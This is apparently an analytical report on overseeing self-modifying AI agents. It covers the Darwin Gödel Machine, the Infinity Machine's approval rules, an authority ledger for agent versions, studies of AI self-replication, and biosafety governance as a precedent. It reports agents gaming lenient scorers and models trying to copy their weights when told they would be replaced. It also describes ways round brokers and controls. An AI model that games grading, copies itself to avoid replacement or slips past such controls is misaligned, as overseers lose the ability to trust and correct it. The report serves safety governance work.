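In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. In the Infinity Machine, a separate "meta agent" looks for weaknesses in recent work and proposes one edit. It has to state its evidence, the cause of the weakness and the tasks it expects to improve. A program later compares these predictions with the results, and a meta agent that often predicts wrongly gets fewer turns. Requiring predictions is useful because, if scores rise on tasks that weren't expected to improve, nobody yet understands the edit.

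| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may change | Its own Python code, including its tools and the way it works through a task | Prompts, tools, skills, stored lessons and the procedure for proposing edits |
| What stays fixed | The underlying language model, the archive of versions and the rule for choosing which version to develop next | The scorers, hidden test data, archive, approval rules and spending limits |
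| Which candidates it keeps | Those that run and can still edit code | Those that pass the approval rules |
| What people review | Researchers monitor scores and code changes | Any gain above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, waits for a person |

Both systems run candidates in isolated environments. The Infinity Machine uses a fresh environment for each run. These environments normally have no network access and never contain the scorers or the hidden test data.

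Testing then proceeds in stages, so weak candidates use little computing power. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new version ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. Versions that pass receive 50 more, and the best continue to a total of 200. Over the 80 rounds, the best version's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, published by Sakana AI, where some of the researchers work, the agent gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and added steps to generate several solutions, choose the best and record failed attempts.

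These changes seem to be real improvements in coding. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the modified one solved 59.5%, so the gains were not specific to one model. The loop also seems to depend on the agent getting better at changing itself, since progress soon levelled off when the researchers let only the original agent write the edits. However, the tests measured only coding. Zhang and colleagues warn that selecting for benchmark scores could amplify misaligned behaviour from one version to the next if the benchmark does not measure that behaviour.

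The Infinity Machine's approval program first checks the files. An edit may change at most 12 files, all in the part that the agent is allowed to modify, and must leave every protected file byte-for-byte identical. The program then compares the candidate with the current version on two sets of tasks, one of which the system keeps out of the improvement process. It rejects any candidate that scores more than 0.03 lower on either set or costs more than 1.5 times as much to run.

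Only one version that the system derived from its own experience has gone through this process. It added four lessons to the agent's stored advice, such as not repeating searches that earlier notes had covered. Its score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the second. The program rejected it because it cost 2.02 times as much, which shows that the approval rules can turn down a candidate with a better score. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the Infinity Machine improves itself. All its reported discoveries came from the original version, often after he had changed the system by hand.

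### When the grader is wrong

Ganesan's agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round. One task was to build the smallest model that could add ten-digit numbers, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). An agent claimed its model had one parameter, after rewriting four others as constants in the program. A stricter count gave five. Ganesan notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers documented similar behaviour. An agent that could edit its scorer could have raised its score without finding a loophole.

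In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their notes or reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading these records is therefore a useful check that takes little effort, although it would not catch an agent that left its exploit out of them.

A grader can be wrong even when it is protected from the agent. In one run, an agent set up a research task for other agents and wrote the scoring range backwards, so that a record-breaking solution would have scored lower than an ordinary one. An automatic test of the grader missed the mistake, and so did another agent assigned to attack the grader. These checks tested whether the grader accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked better solutions higher. The mistake did no harm because nobody found a record-breaking solution.

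Holding changes that produce large gains for human review is a sensible response to both kinds of fault, for the same reason that an unexpectedly large saving should stop a training run. But the Infinity Machine's threshold of 0.3 could not have triggered a review on those tasks, because its current version already scored 0.927 out of 1 and no candidate could have gained more than 0.073. A candidate that scored 0.99 would have removed 86% of the remaining shortfall and gone into use without human review. A threshold based on the share of the shortfall removed would have held that candidate for review.

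### Activation and replacement

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not discard versions for scoring badly. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so an approval rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line of development. A company could keep such versions in an isolated environment for further research without letting them do real work, by requiring separate permissions to keep a version and to activate it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a successful update is evidence that the update is useful, but not permission to use it more widely.

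Even small changes can need their own approval. Suppose an agent notes that a customer's refund went through without a second signature. The note is harmless as a record of one case, but if the agent later turns it into the rule "refunds don't need a second signature", it applies to every refund. A reviewer who approved the agent's note-taking has not approved that rule, so turning a record into a rule needs a separate check.

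Some agents use a change as soon as they write it, which leaves no time for a check. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while it works on a software problem. Reviewers have to approve the range of tools such an agent may write in advance, and the outer limits on the agent have to hold for any tool within that range.

If an active version fails, staff can restore an earlier one. The Infinity Machine keeps every version for this purpose. But restoring the old code does not remove what the failed version wrote, including notes, files and newer versions based on it, so staff also need to know which versions descend from which. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found plenty of work on blocking harmful changes but little evidence on repairing the descendants of a change that had already got through.

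### Why separate approvals are not enough

Small allowances can add up over successive versions. The Infinity Machine's rules compare each candidate with the version in use, and each accepted candidate becomes the basis for the next comparison. If ten candidates in a row each cost 1.5 times as much as the one before, the last would cost about 58 times as much as the original (1.5¹⁰). Scores could also fall by 0.03 each time, a total of 0.3, without any candidate breaking the rule. Comparing each candidate with the original as well would prevent this.

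Versions that run at the same time cause a different problem. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) illustrates it with a payments agent that may spend up to 100 units. The agent produces two modified versions of itself. Reviewers examine each one, find the changes harmless and let it keep the original agent's limit. Each approval is reasonable on its own, but the two versions may together spend 200 units, a total that nobody approved. If each version produces two more on the same terms, those four new versions may together spend 400.

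Adding up the permissions held by an agent's copies can miss risks that arise when the copies work together. For example, if one copy can read confidential records and another can send messages outside the company, they can leak a record together even though neither could do so alone. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents receive permission to act and named limits on combined authority as one of the two main remaining gaps.

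### Dividing authority among versions

Zhu and Wang's solution is to divide authority instead of copying it. They keep a ledger outside the agents' control, which records every version, its parent, what it may do and how much it has spent. Each protected action, such as a payment, has to pass through a broker, a program that checks the ledger before allowing it. For any original grant, the ledger enforces

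amount already spent + total still available to active versions ≤ original grant.

Suppose the payments agent has spent 30 of its 100 units when reviewers approve a new version to replace it. The ledger sets aside the remaining 70 and blocks further spending by the old version. It then retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so that a crash cannot leave both able to spend. The approval must come from somebody outside the control of whoever proposed the change, so approval from ten copies of the agent would not count.

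If the version with 70 units forks into two, it retires and its children receive at most 70 units between them. One might receive 40 and the other 30. In the prototype, each type of permitted action can also belong to only one child.

**Revocation.** Staff can revoke a version, which also revokes every version descended from it. This works even if a descendant was offline and received no message, because the broker will refuse its next protected action. A version from the revoked line can return only when no version in that group of agents is active and an independent authority has issued a new grant. Renaming the version or deleting the record of its parent would not lift the revocation.

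**Rollback.** Suppose the child with 40 units proves faulty after spending 25, and staff want to restore the original code. The restored agent counts as a new version and needs new approval. It receives at most the 15 units the faulty child had left, even though the same code once had a limit of 100. By then the agents have spent 55 units, which leaves 45 for the restored version and the other child. Without this rule, an agent could renew its budget by going back to an earlier version of itself.

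The ledger also limits what all active versions may do at any one time, even if someone issues a new grant.

### How well the ledger works

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test decisions in advance, 14 that the ledger should allow and 18 that it should refuse. Twenty-four of the 32 concern a single change to one of six parts of an agent, such as its code, its memory policy or the model it uses. For each part, one change is a harmless rewrite, one reduces the agent's authority, one expands it and one weakens a control. The other eight decisions involve succession, such as splitting a budget between siblings or returning to an old version. They ran all 32 through two command interfaces, for 64 replays, and the ledger produced the expected result every time. It also recovered correctly when they interrupted a replacement at 16 points.

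They compared it with four simpler rules, using simplified models of the rules instead of real products:

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Keep authority for as long as the session lasts | 14 |
| Refuse any version whose code or settings have changed | 18 |
| Revoke along recorded lines of delegation | 23 |
| Check each version separately against its parent's limit | 29 |
| The ledger | 32 |

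The rule that checks each version separately did well because most of the test cases involve a single change. It missed the duplicated budget and two cases involving authority inherited from earlier versions. The total of 29 is therefore weak evidence of how often such a rule would fail in a company that runs many versions at once. The ledger's perfect score is also unsurprising, since Zhu and Wang designed both the ledger and the test cases. It shows that their program follows their rules, but not that the rules cover every problem that would arise in practice.

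Zhu and Wang also built adapters for two public systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and OurArk, which keeps versioned records of agents and their descendants. Each adapter reproduced all 32 decisions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine test, they used the system's own editing tool to apply one edit they had written themselves, then restarted the edited agent as a separate process. The broker accepted the edited agent's request and refused the old version's. Zhu and Wang did not run the full loop in which the agent writes and selects its own changes, so nobody has yet shown that the ledger can handle 80 versions in two weeks.

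Mathematical proofs show that authority can't multiply through replacement, forking or rollback, provided that every protected action goes through the broker. The ledger must also record every version's parent, keep authentic and permanent records, and include in its description of each action everything that matters for the decision. An agent that finds a forgotten password to the payment system can bypass the broker, and the proofs then don't cover what it can spend. The prototype also doesn't check the identity of whoever sends it an approval, so a company using it would have to add that check.

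The prototype would be restrictive in ordinary work. Helpers often need the same permission, such as reading one set of files, but the prototype lets only one active version hold each type of permission. Zhu and Wang's general theory allows several holders as long as the ledger counts them. Software teams routinely merge separate changes, but neither the theory nor the prototype lets two versions merge and combine their authority, so a merged version would need a new grant.

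The method's main limitation is that it restricts authority but does not show that a change is good. The ledger records an independent reviewer's approval of a version but does not check the reviewer's reasons. A faulty payments agent with 70 units can send all 70 to the wrong people without breaking a rule. Zhu and Wang's ledger limits how much a version can do if tests like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Infinity Machine are wrong about whether it works.

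### Whether agents can copy themselves

The ledger can treat an approved copy as a fork with unchanged code. An agent that copied itself without permission would not register its copies, so the ledger would help only by blocking them from protected actions. The danger depends on whether agents can replicate and whether they would try, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) calls capability and propensity.

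In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues made an early claim that AI systems can copy themselves, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested agents built on two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They reported that the agent using Meta's model made a live, separate copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the agent using Alibaba's model did so in 90%. Making a working copy is a necessary step towards autonomous replication, but a short trial does not show that copies could obtain their own resources or keep running once somebody tried to remove them.

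In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute examined these other steps with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running for a long time. The institute tested five leading models and concluded that they posed no credible threat of replication at the time, although they succeeded on many of the tasks and were improving quickly. The models struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably.

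UK AISI ran every test in an isolated environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. It tested the tasks needed for replication separately and never asked a model to carry out the whole sequence. A model that cannot do one of these tasks probably cannot replicate, but passing every test does not show that a model can combine the tasks.

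The institute later reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. An agent must succeed in all four areas to replicate, so a 60% success rate on separate tasks can correspond to a much lower chance of replicating. An agent with an independent 60% chance in each area would complete all four about 13% of the time. If it succeeded 80% of the time in three areas and never in the fourth, its average would also be 60%, but it could not replicate at all. The institute says that the improvements appear only in controlled, simplified environments, and it considered models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

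The 2026 result is more serious because it covers more of the sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports the first test to combine autonomous hacking with replication of a complete working system, which weakens the reassurance that models could do only the separate parts. The study tested only capability, so it does not suggest that a model would do this without instructions.

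### Whether agents would try

Tests of an agent's propensity to copy itself must avoid asking it to do so. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), researchers had agents run a service under heavy load on a realistic computer cluster and watched whether they would decide to copy themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service, so an agent might copy itself to stay available.

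The results of tests for unauthorised copying need careful interpretation, because ordinary scaling software also starts more instances under heavy load. Such a test works only if it is clear how many instances the agent is allowed to start.

According to Transformer, UK AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2024 study in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after being told that they would be replaced. These findings are compatible if "spontaneously" means in ordinary use, since the researchers in the 2024 study introduced the threat of replacement. But developers do replace models, and a model in ordinary use could learn that it will be replaced.

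*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews the quality of 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025. The two studies on replication had conflicting results, and Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence "speculative". This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. The mid-2025 cutoff also excludes the 2026 result on capability.

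None of the 19 studies provided strong evidence about behaviour in real use. Uuk and colleagues point out that this may never change for the most dangerous abilities, because the most realistic test would be to let an agent try to replicate on the open internet, which no responsible researcher would do. People who write permissions for copying therefore have to plan for agents whose ability to replicate nobody has fully measured.

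### How copies multiply

Copies that make further copies can be counted in generations:

N = N₀Rᵗ,

where N₀ is the number of copies at the start, t is the number of generations, and R is the average number of surviving copies that each copy produces per generation. If a copy is itself still running in the next generation, it counts as one of the survivors. Starting with 100 copies, two values of R give very different results:

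| Generation | R = 0.8 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 150 |
| 5 | 33 | 759 |
| 10 | 11 | 5,767 |

If R is the average number of successors that replace each copy in the next generation, the population stays the same size at R = 1. At R = 0.8 it is dying out, and at R = 1.5 it is almost 58 times as large after ten generations.

R is the number of copies each copy tries to make, multiplied by the share that survive. If each copy attempts three and half of them survive, R is 1.5. If better barriers and faster removal cut the surviving share to 27%, R falls to about 0.8. Defenders can therefore make the population shrink without stopping every copy, and with three attempts per copy they need to stop just over two-thirds.

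A shrinking population can still do harm. At R = 0.8, the original 100 copies would produce about 400 more before the last one disappeared, and any of them might steal data or damage a system. The formula also leaves out the length of a generation. Ten generations take ten hours if each takes an hour, and more than two months if each takes a week. In the slower case, staff have time to investigate before acting.

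R would fall as suitable computers ran out or defenders learned to recognise the copies, and could rise if the copies improved themselves. When there are few copies, they might all disappear by chance even if R were above one. UK AISI's success rates aren't enough to calculate R, because they don't measure how many copies an agent would attempt or how long each would last. The formula is more useful for showing which quantities a permission has to control.

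### What permission to copy should specify

A limit on the number of copies has to apply to the total, including copies made by other copies. Suppose a company allows each agent to start up to 20 helpers. If helpers count as agents, those 20 can start 400 more, which can start another 8,000, without any agent breaking the rule. The permission should also state whether copies may make copies at all. If they may not, growth stops after one generation.

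The permission should name the machines on which copies may run, because staff can remove only the copies they can reach. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, can't stop a copy on somebody else's hardware.

Each copy also needs an expiry time. If its credentials expire after six hours unless somebody renews them, a forgotten copy loses access without anyone having to find it. Reviewers should not let an agent renew its copies' credentials, since it could then keep them running indefinitely. A copy's permission should also end if it edits itself, because it is then a new version.

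A copy's budget should come out of its parent's, following Zhu and Wang's rule for a fork, and should cover computing power as well as money. Twenty copies that share 100 units can spend no more than one agent with the same limit, even if something goes wrong with all of them at once. If each copy had a separate budget, the total limit would grow with the number of copies.

To recall a family, staff need to be able to revoke it in the ledger and shut down its processes from outside. Revocation prevents new protected actions, but leaves the processes running, and they can continue any work that doesn't need the broker. Staff should test the recall procedure before they need it, by starting a full set of copies, recalling them and then checking independently whether anything is still running.

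For the slow research agent, a complete permission might allow 20 copies of the reviewed version to test ideas on one named cluster for six hours, sharing 400 chip-hours. None of them could copy or edit itself, and the engineer on duty could stop them all with a single instruction. If three copies crashed, the agent could replace them using the remaining chip-hours. The team would have to request permission to run more than 20 copies at once.

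## Approval of hazardous research, in biology and in AI

Biologists have graded hazardous experiments for half a century. A scientist who wants to work with a dangerous microbe must describe the work, use a laboratory that suits the hazard and, for riskier experiments, get permission before starting. This system is the closest precedent for the staged authorisation of research by AI agents, and its rules and failures are equally useful to study.

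### From a voluntary pause to graded containment

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether microbes that carried it might spread or cause disease in new ways. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off some of these experiments until they understood the hazards better. The letter had no legal force, but researchers largely complied.

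In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. They also recommended host organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which would limit the harm if the physical barriers leaked. They recommended postponing a few experiments because they thought no available containment was good enough.

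The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into its Guidelines in 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) credits the Guidelines with establishing the biosafety framework for much of today's research. Compliance is a condition of NIH funding, so NIH could enforce the Guidelines without a law. NIH relaxed them over the following years as evidence showed that many experiments were safer than people had feared. Graded rules made this easier because NIH could move one type of experiment to a lower grade without revisiting the rules for the others.

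### Who approves an experiment

Biosafety rules rate the microbe and the laboratory separately. Risk groups 1 to 4 rank microbes and other biological agents by the harm they can do to people. Biosafety levels 1 to 4 describe the laboratory:

| Level | Typical hazard | Typical containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents not known to make healthy adults ill | An ordinary laboratory with good hygiene |
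| 2 | Agents that cause disease of moderate severity | Restricted access, protective clothing, and cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them | Cabinets for all open work, controlled airflow and two sets of doors |
| 4 | Agents that cause life-threatening disease, often with no vaccine or treatment | A separate, sealed area with air-supplied suits or fully enclosed cabinets |

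The two numbers often match, but the level also depends on the procedure. Growing a large volume of an agent, for example, can require a higher level than testing a small sample of it.

Under the current Guidelines, the lead scientist assesses the risk and proposes a containment level. The institution's biosafety committee then reviews the proposal. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. Some low-risk experiments are exempt, and others can begin once the scientist notifies the committee. Most genetic work on agents that cause human disease needs the committee's approval first, and a small number of the most hazardous experiments also need approval from NIH.

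Under a draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August 2026, the grade would also determine who may relax the rules. At present a committee must get NIH's approval before it lowers containment for any project. The draft would let committees lower containment themselves for biological agents in risk group 2, but a first request involving risk group 3 or 4 would still go to NIH. It would also let a single committee member approve some low-risk work, which the current rules forbid. An AI company could adopt the same principle by letting the team that runs an AI agent tighten the barriers at any time, but requiring permission from outside the team to loosen them.

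The draft's reporting requirements also depend on the level. Institutions would have to tell NIH about any incident at level 3 or 4, even if an exposure was only possible. They would not have to tell NIH about a bite from a laboratory animal at level 1, but they would have to post all incident reports, including minor ones, on a public website. The consultation closed on 19 October, and the draft was still under consideration in late November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes.

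### Experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous

A risk group describes a biological agent as it is when an experiment starts, but some experiments change the agent so that it needs stronger containment. Research that gives an agent new or stronger properties is called gain-of-function research. The dispute over it began in earnest in 2011, when two teams adapted bird flu to spread between mammals. Reviewers face the same difficulty with AI agents that modify themselves, because the modified version may be more capable than the one they assessed.

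The US government has changed its approach several times since then. In 2012 it issued its first policy on such "dual-use" research, which can help or harm, and in 2014 it issued another for research institutions. In October 2014 it paused new funding for certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced case-by-case review of work that could create a potential pandemic pathogen. According to NIH, a 2024 policy merged and replaced these earlier schemes.

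The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump directed officials by executive order to replace it and to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) put the order into effect on 18 June. As the University of Maine told its researchers, NIH ended support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

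The replacement took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, if the research is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The list of outcomes closely follows the one in NIH's *Implementation Update* of May 2025, but it covers greater susceptibility to disease in animals and plants as well as in people.

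Research that could potentially produce one of these outcomes may still receive funding if it passes a series of checks:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project might qualify. If it might, the scientist and a review group at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
2. If a funding agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
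3. A single national review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides, and the institution checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

If the work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of prohibited research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Permissions for AI agents need this sort of stopping rule because it takes effect without people first having to agree on the cause.

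The process depends heavily on the scientist's initial statement, since a scientist who answers "no" avoids the later steps. To discourage false answers, funding agencies check the statements, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

### The rule that applies now

By late November 2026 the prohibition was government policy, but it was unclear whether the review process was working. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects flagged in 2025 will stay paused until NIH has issued its own requirements and the review body exists. The policy's deadlines were 17 November for the requirements and 18 October for the review body. On 24 November Harvard Medical School still listed the projects as paused and advised institutions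 to watch for guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review groups. The NIH Guidelines and separate federal regulations on the most dangerous agents and toxins still apply.

The prohibition applies only to federally funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must report privately funded work of this kind, but the policy doesn't prohibit that work. For institutions with no federal funding, the whole scheme is voluntary. According to the policy, a complete ban would need further legislation.

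The policy's definitions also leave much to judgement. Research "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", a phrase two careful reviewers could easily interpret differently. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report, says that 40 projects remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told Huxiu that the policy could prove too strict or too lax.

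The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, welcomes the flexible review of borderline cases because no list could anticipate every experiment. He has a point about lists, but flexible review needs reviewers. One project that stopped in June 2025 had by late November waited 17 months for a decision that nobody was yet in a position to make.

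### Three kinds of research by AI agents

Biosafety reviewers look for the step at which a project becomes hazardous and put the approval before it. That step comes at different points in biological design, in tests of an AI system's ability to attack computers, and in AI development. The approvals should differ accordingly:

| | Biological design | Cyber-capability testing | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
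| **Hazardous step** | Ordering or making the DNA that an agent has designed | Running an attack that could reach a real system | Running edited training code, or giving research work to the model it produces |
| **Environment** | Computers with no route to DNA suppliers or laboratory robots, followed by a laboratory suited to the most dangerous plausible product | A closed network of simulated targets, with monitoring switched on throughout | An isolated cluster whose limits, logs and tests the agent cannot edit |
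| **Who should approve it** | The full biosafety committee and, where the July policy applies, the funding agency on the national review body's advice | A security officer outside the testing team | A safety lead who does not report to the research team |
| **Separate approval for results** | Yes, for designs and methods that could cause harm | Yes, for attack tools and unrepaired flaws, though not usually for overall scores | Yes, for model weights and for methods that would speed up others' research |

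AI agents already help design and test biological products. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from Stanford and the Arc Institute, published in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria and might lead to new treatments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds to make a protein more cheaply. People still had to keep the laboratory running.

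The July policy covers proposals to make a dangerous agent that a computer has designed, but generally not the design work itself. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new government group will monitor this area instead. There is a good argument for leaving design work out of the policy, since a design can't infect anyone and much of the same work serves medicine. But a design is also a file, and somebody in another country could use it to make the agent without asking the committee that reviewed the original project. A company should therefore require approval before a hazardous design leaves the isolated environment, as well as before anyone orders the DNA.

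DNA suppliers provide another check because they can refuse suspicious orders. Under NIH guidance issued in November, federally funded researchers have until 13 July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that Congress would have to extend the requirement to other buyers. A private AI company that runs its own laboratory could fall outside both the research policy and the screening policy, and its internal approval might then be the only check before it places an order. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) presents a strategy with several layers of protection, which makes sense when each layer has gaps like these.

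**Cyber-capability testing.** A biological design becomes dangerous only when somebody makes it, whereas testing whether an agent can break into a computer requires letting it try. Approval therefore has to come before the test, and it should name the model, its tools, the targets and the person who can stop the run. After the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the officer should also confirm that monitoring is on. Running the same test on a more capable model counts as a new experiment.

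A test on simulated targets can also create a real hazard. If the simulated network runs the same software as hospitals and banks, an agent may discover a flaw that also affects them. The testers should tell the software's maintainers and give them time to fix the flaw before publishing details. The testers can usually publish the model's overall score sooner, because it helps outsiders judge the risk without showing them how to carry out the attack.

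**AI development.** Unlike a virus, an AI model can take part in the research, so a safety lead has to decide whether a new model may write training code. As in the five-stage example, that decision needs its own request. Results also need careful handling, since a method that makes training much cheaper would help every developer, including those with weak safeguards.

### How much AI helps people in a laboratory

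The biological hazard depends on how much an AI system helps someone with the practical work. The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a 2026 paper by the research organisation Active Site. Between June and August 2025, Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5.2%) and five in the internet group (about 6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

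The trial had nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a substantial effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the range of plausible values ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within a summer, but weaker evidence that they gave no help.

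One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. But SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. This makes the result less reassuring about future models, which may make fewer mistakes even if tacit knowledge remains just as hard to acquire. No comparable trial has tested the models of 2026.

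Skilled people may gain more. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These findings are compatible with the trial's, because a group with trained staff and a laboratory can recognise bad advice and act on good advice. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its judgement doesn't establish whether Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released five months later, crosses the threshold.

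Reviewers of a biological project should therefore consider who could act on the results. A vague answer to a novice may carry little risk, but a detailed design sent to an expert team carries a great deal. The trial's result is not reassuring about cyber-attacks, where an agent can do the practical work itself.

### Permission to publish

The bird flu experiments were finished, and drafts were already with journals, when a US advisory board recommended in December 2011 that the two teams leave important details out of their papers. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared within months. Whether or not that was the right outcome, the board was deciding what to do about knowledge that already existed.

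The July 2026 policy moves part of the decision to before the research is funded. The plan approved at that stage can require the scientist to warn journals before submitting a paper and can restrict how the team shares information. The policy places few demands on journals, which "could consider" stricter review, and does not address scientists who post manuscripts online without going to a journal.

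Delaying publication can be better than keeping research secret. In October 2025, Hindustan Times reports, researchers published evidence that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The screening companies had written and distributed fixes before the paper appeared, so the public learned about a type of weakness without being left exposed to that particular one. Delay works when somebody can fix the problem and the fix reaches most users. It would not have helped with the bird flu papers, because nobody can update human immunity the way a company updates software.

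For research by AI agents, the permission should state in advance what may leave the isolated environment, in what form and with whose approval. An agent can write and send a report in minutes, so there is no time to work out a publication policy after it finds something.

### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

Biologists broadly agree on how to classify familiar biological agents, and they have had decades to revise the lists. AI companies use different thresholds for similar dangers, and the same model can become more dangerous when given a new tool. Inspection also differs. An inspector can measure a laboratory's airflow, test its filters and check the samples in its freezer against the register, but a computing cluster's settings may change within hours of its approval.

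The July policy distinguishes biosafety, which prevents accidents, from biosecurity, which prevents theft and misuse by people. An AI agent requires both kinds of protection against the agent itself. A microbe can spread and mutate, but it can't plan, so safety cabinets aren't designed to contain something that looks for their weaknesses or deceives inspectors. An AI agent may do both, as a dishonest member of staff might, so procedures meant only to prevent accidents are too weak a model for containing it.

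Copying makes mistakes harder to reverse. A laboratory that sends a dangerous sample to the wrong address can ask for it back and find out who handled it. If it sends a file, the recipient may have passed on perfect copies before anyone notices. Approval before release therefore matters more in AI than in biology, where officials have some chance of finding and destroying what got out.

Biosafety has not prevented serious accidents. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, killed dozens of people in 1979. The authorities blamed bad meat, but investigators later mapped the cases and found them in a line downwind of a military plant, as Hindustan Times recounts. The plant belonged to a secret weapons programme, so the accident is better evidence about secrecy than about the NIH Guidelines. A *BMJ* article that Homeland Security News Wire summarised in November 2026 concludes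 that laboratory leaks are not uncommon.

These records show that containment fails, but researchers can't use them to estimate how often graded approval has prevented a failure. For that, they would need to know how many hazardous experiments took place and how many accidents would have followed without the rules. The strongest support for grading is the more modest point that it has let a great deal of low-risk biology go ahead with little delay while reviewers concentrated on the dangerous work, and that it has remained in use through repeated changes of mind about which work counts as dangerous.

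AI developers don't have even an incomplete accident record of this kind. They could start one by publishing minor incidents as well as those that make the news, as NIH's draft would require laboratories to do, and they would not need to agree on hazard classes first.

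## Who reviews, and what the law requires

American biosafety committees must include outsiders. AI companies follow no comparable rule when they review their own research, and they usually decide which outsiders to let in. The word "independent" therefore covers very different arrangements, which are easier to compare by asking five questions:

- Who appoints and pays the reviewer? A company that can drop a reviewer has no need to ask for a kinder report.
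- What may the reviewer see? Test scores are much weaker evidence than training records, monitoring logs and private conversations with staff.
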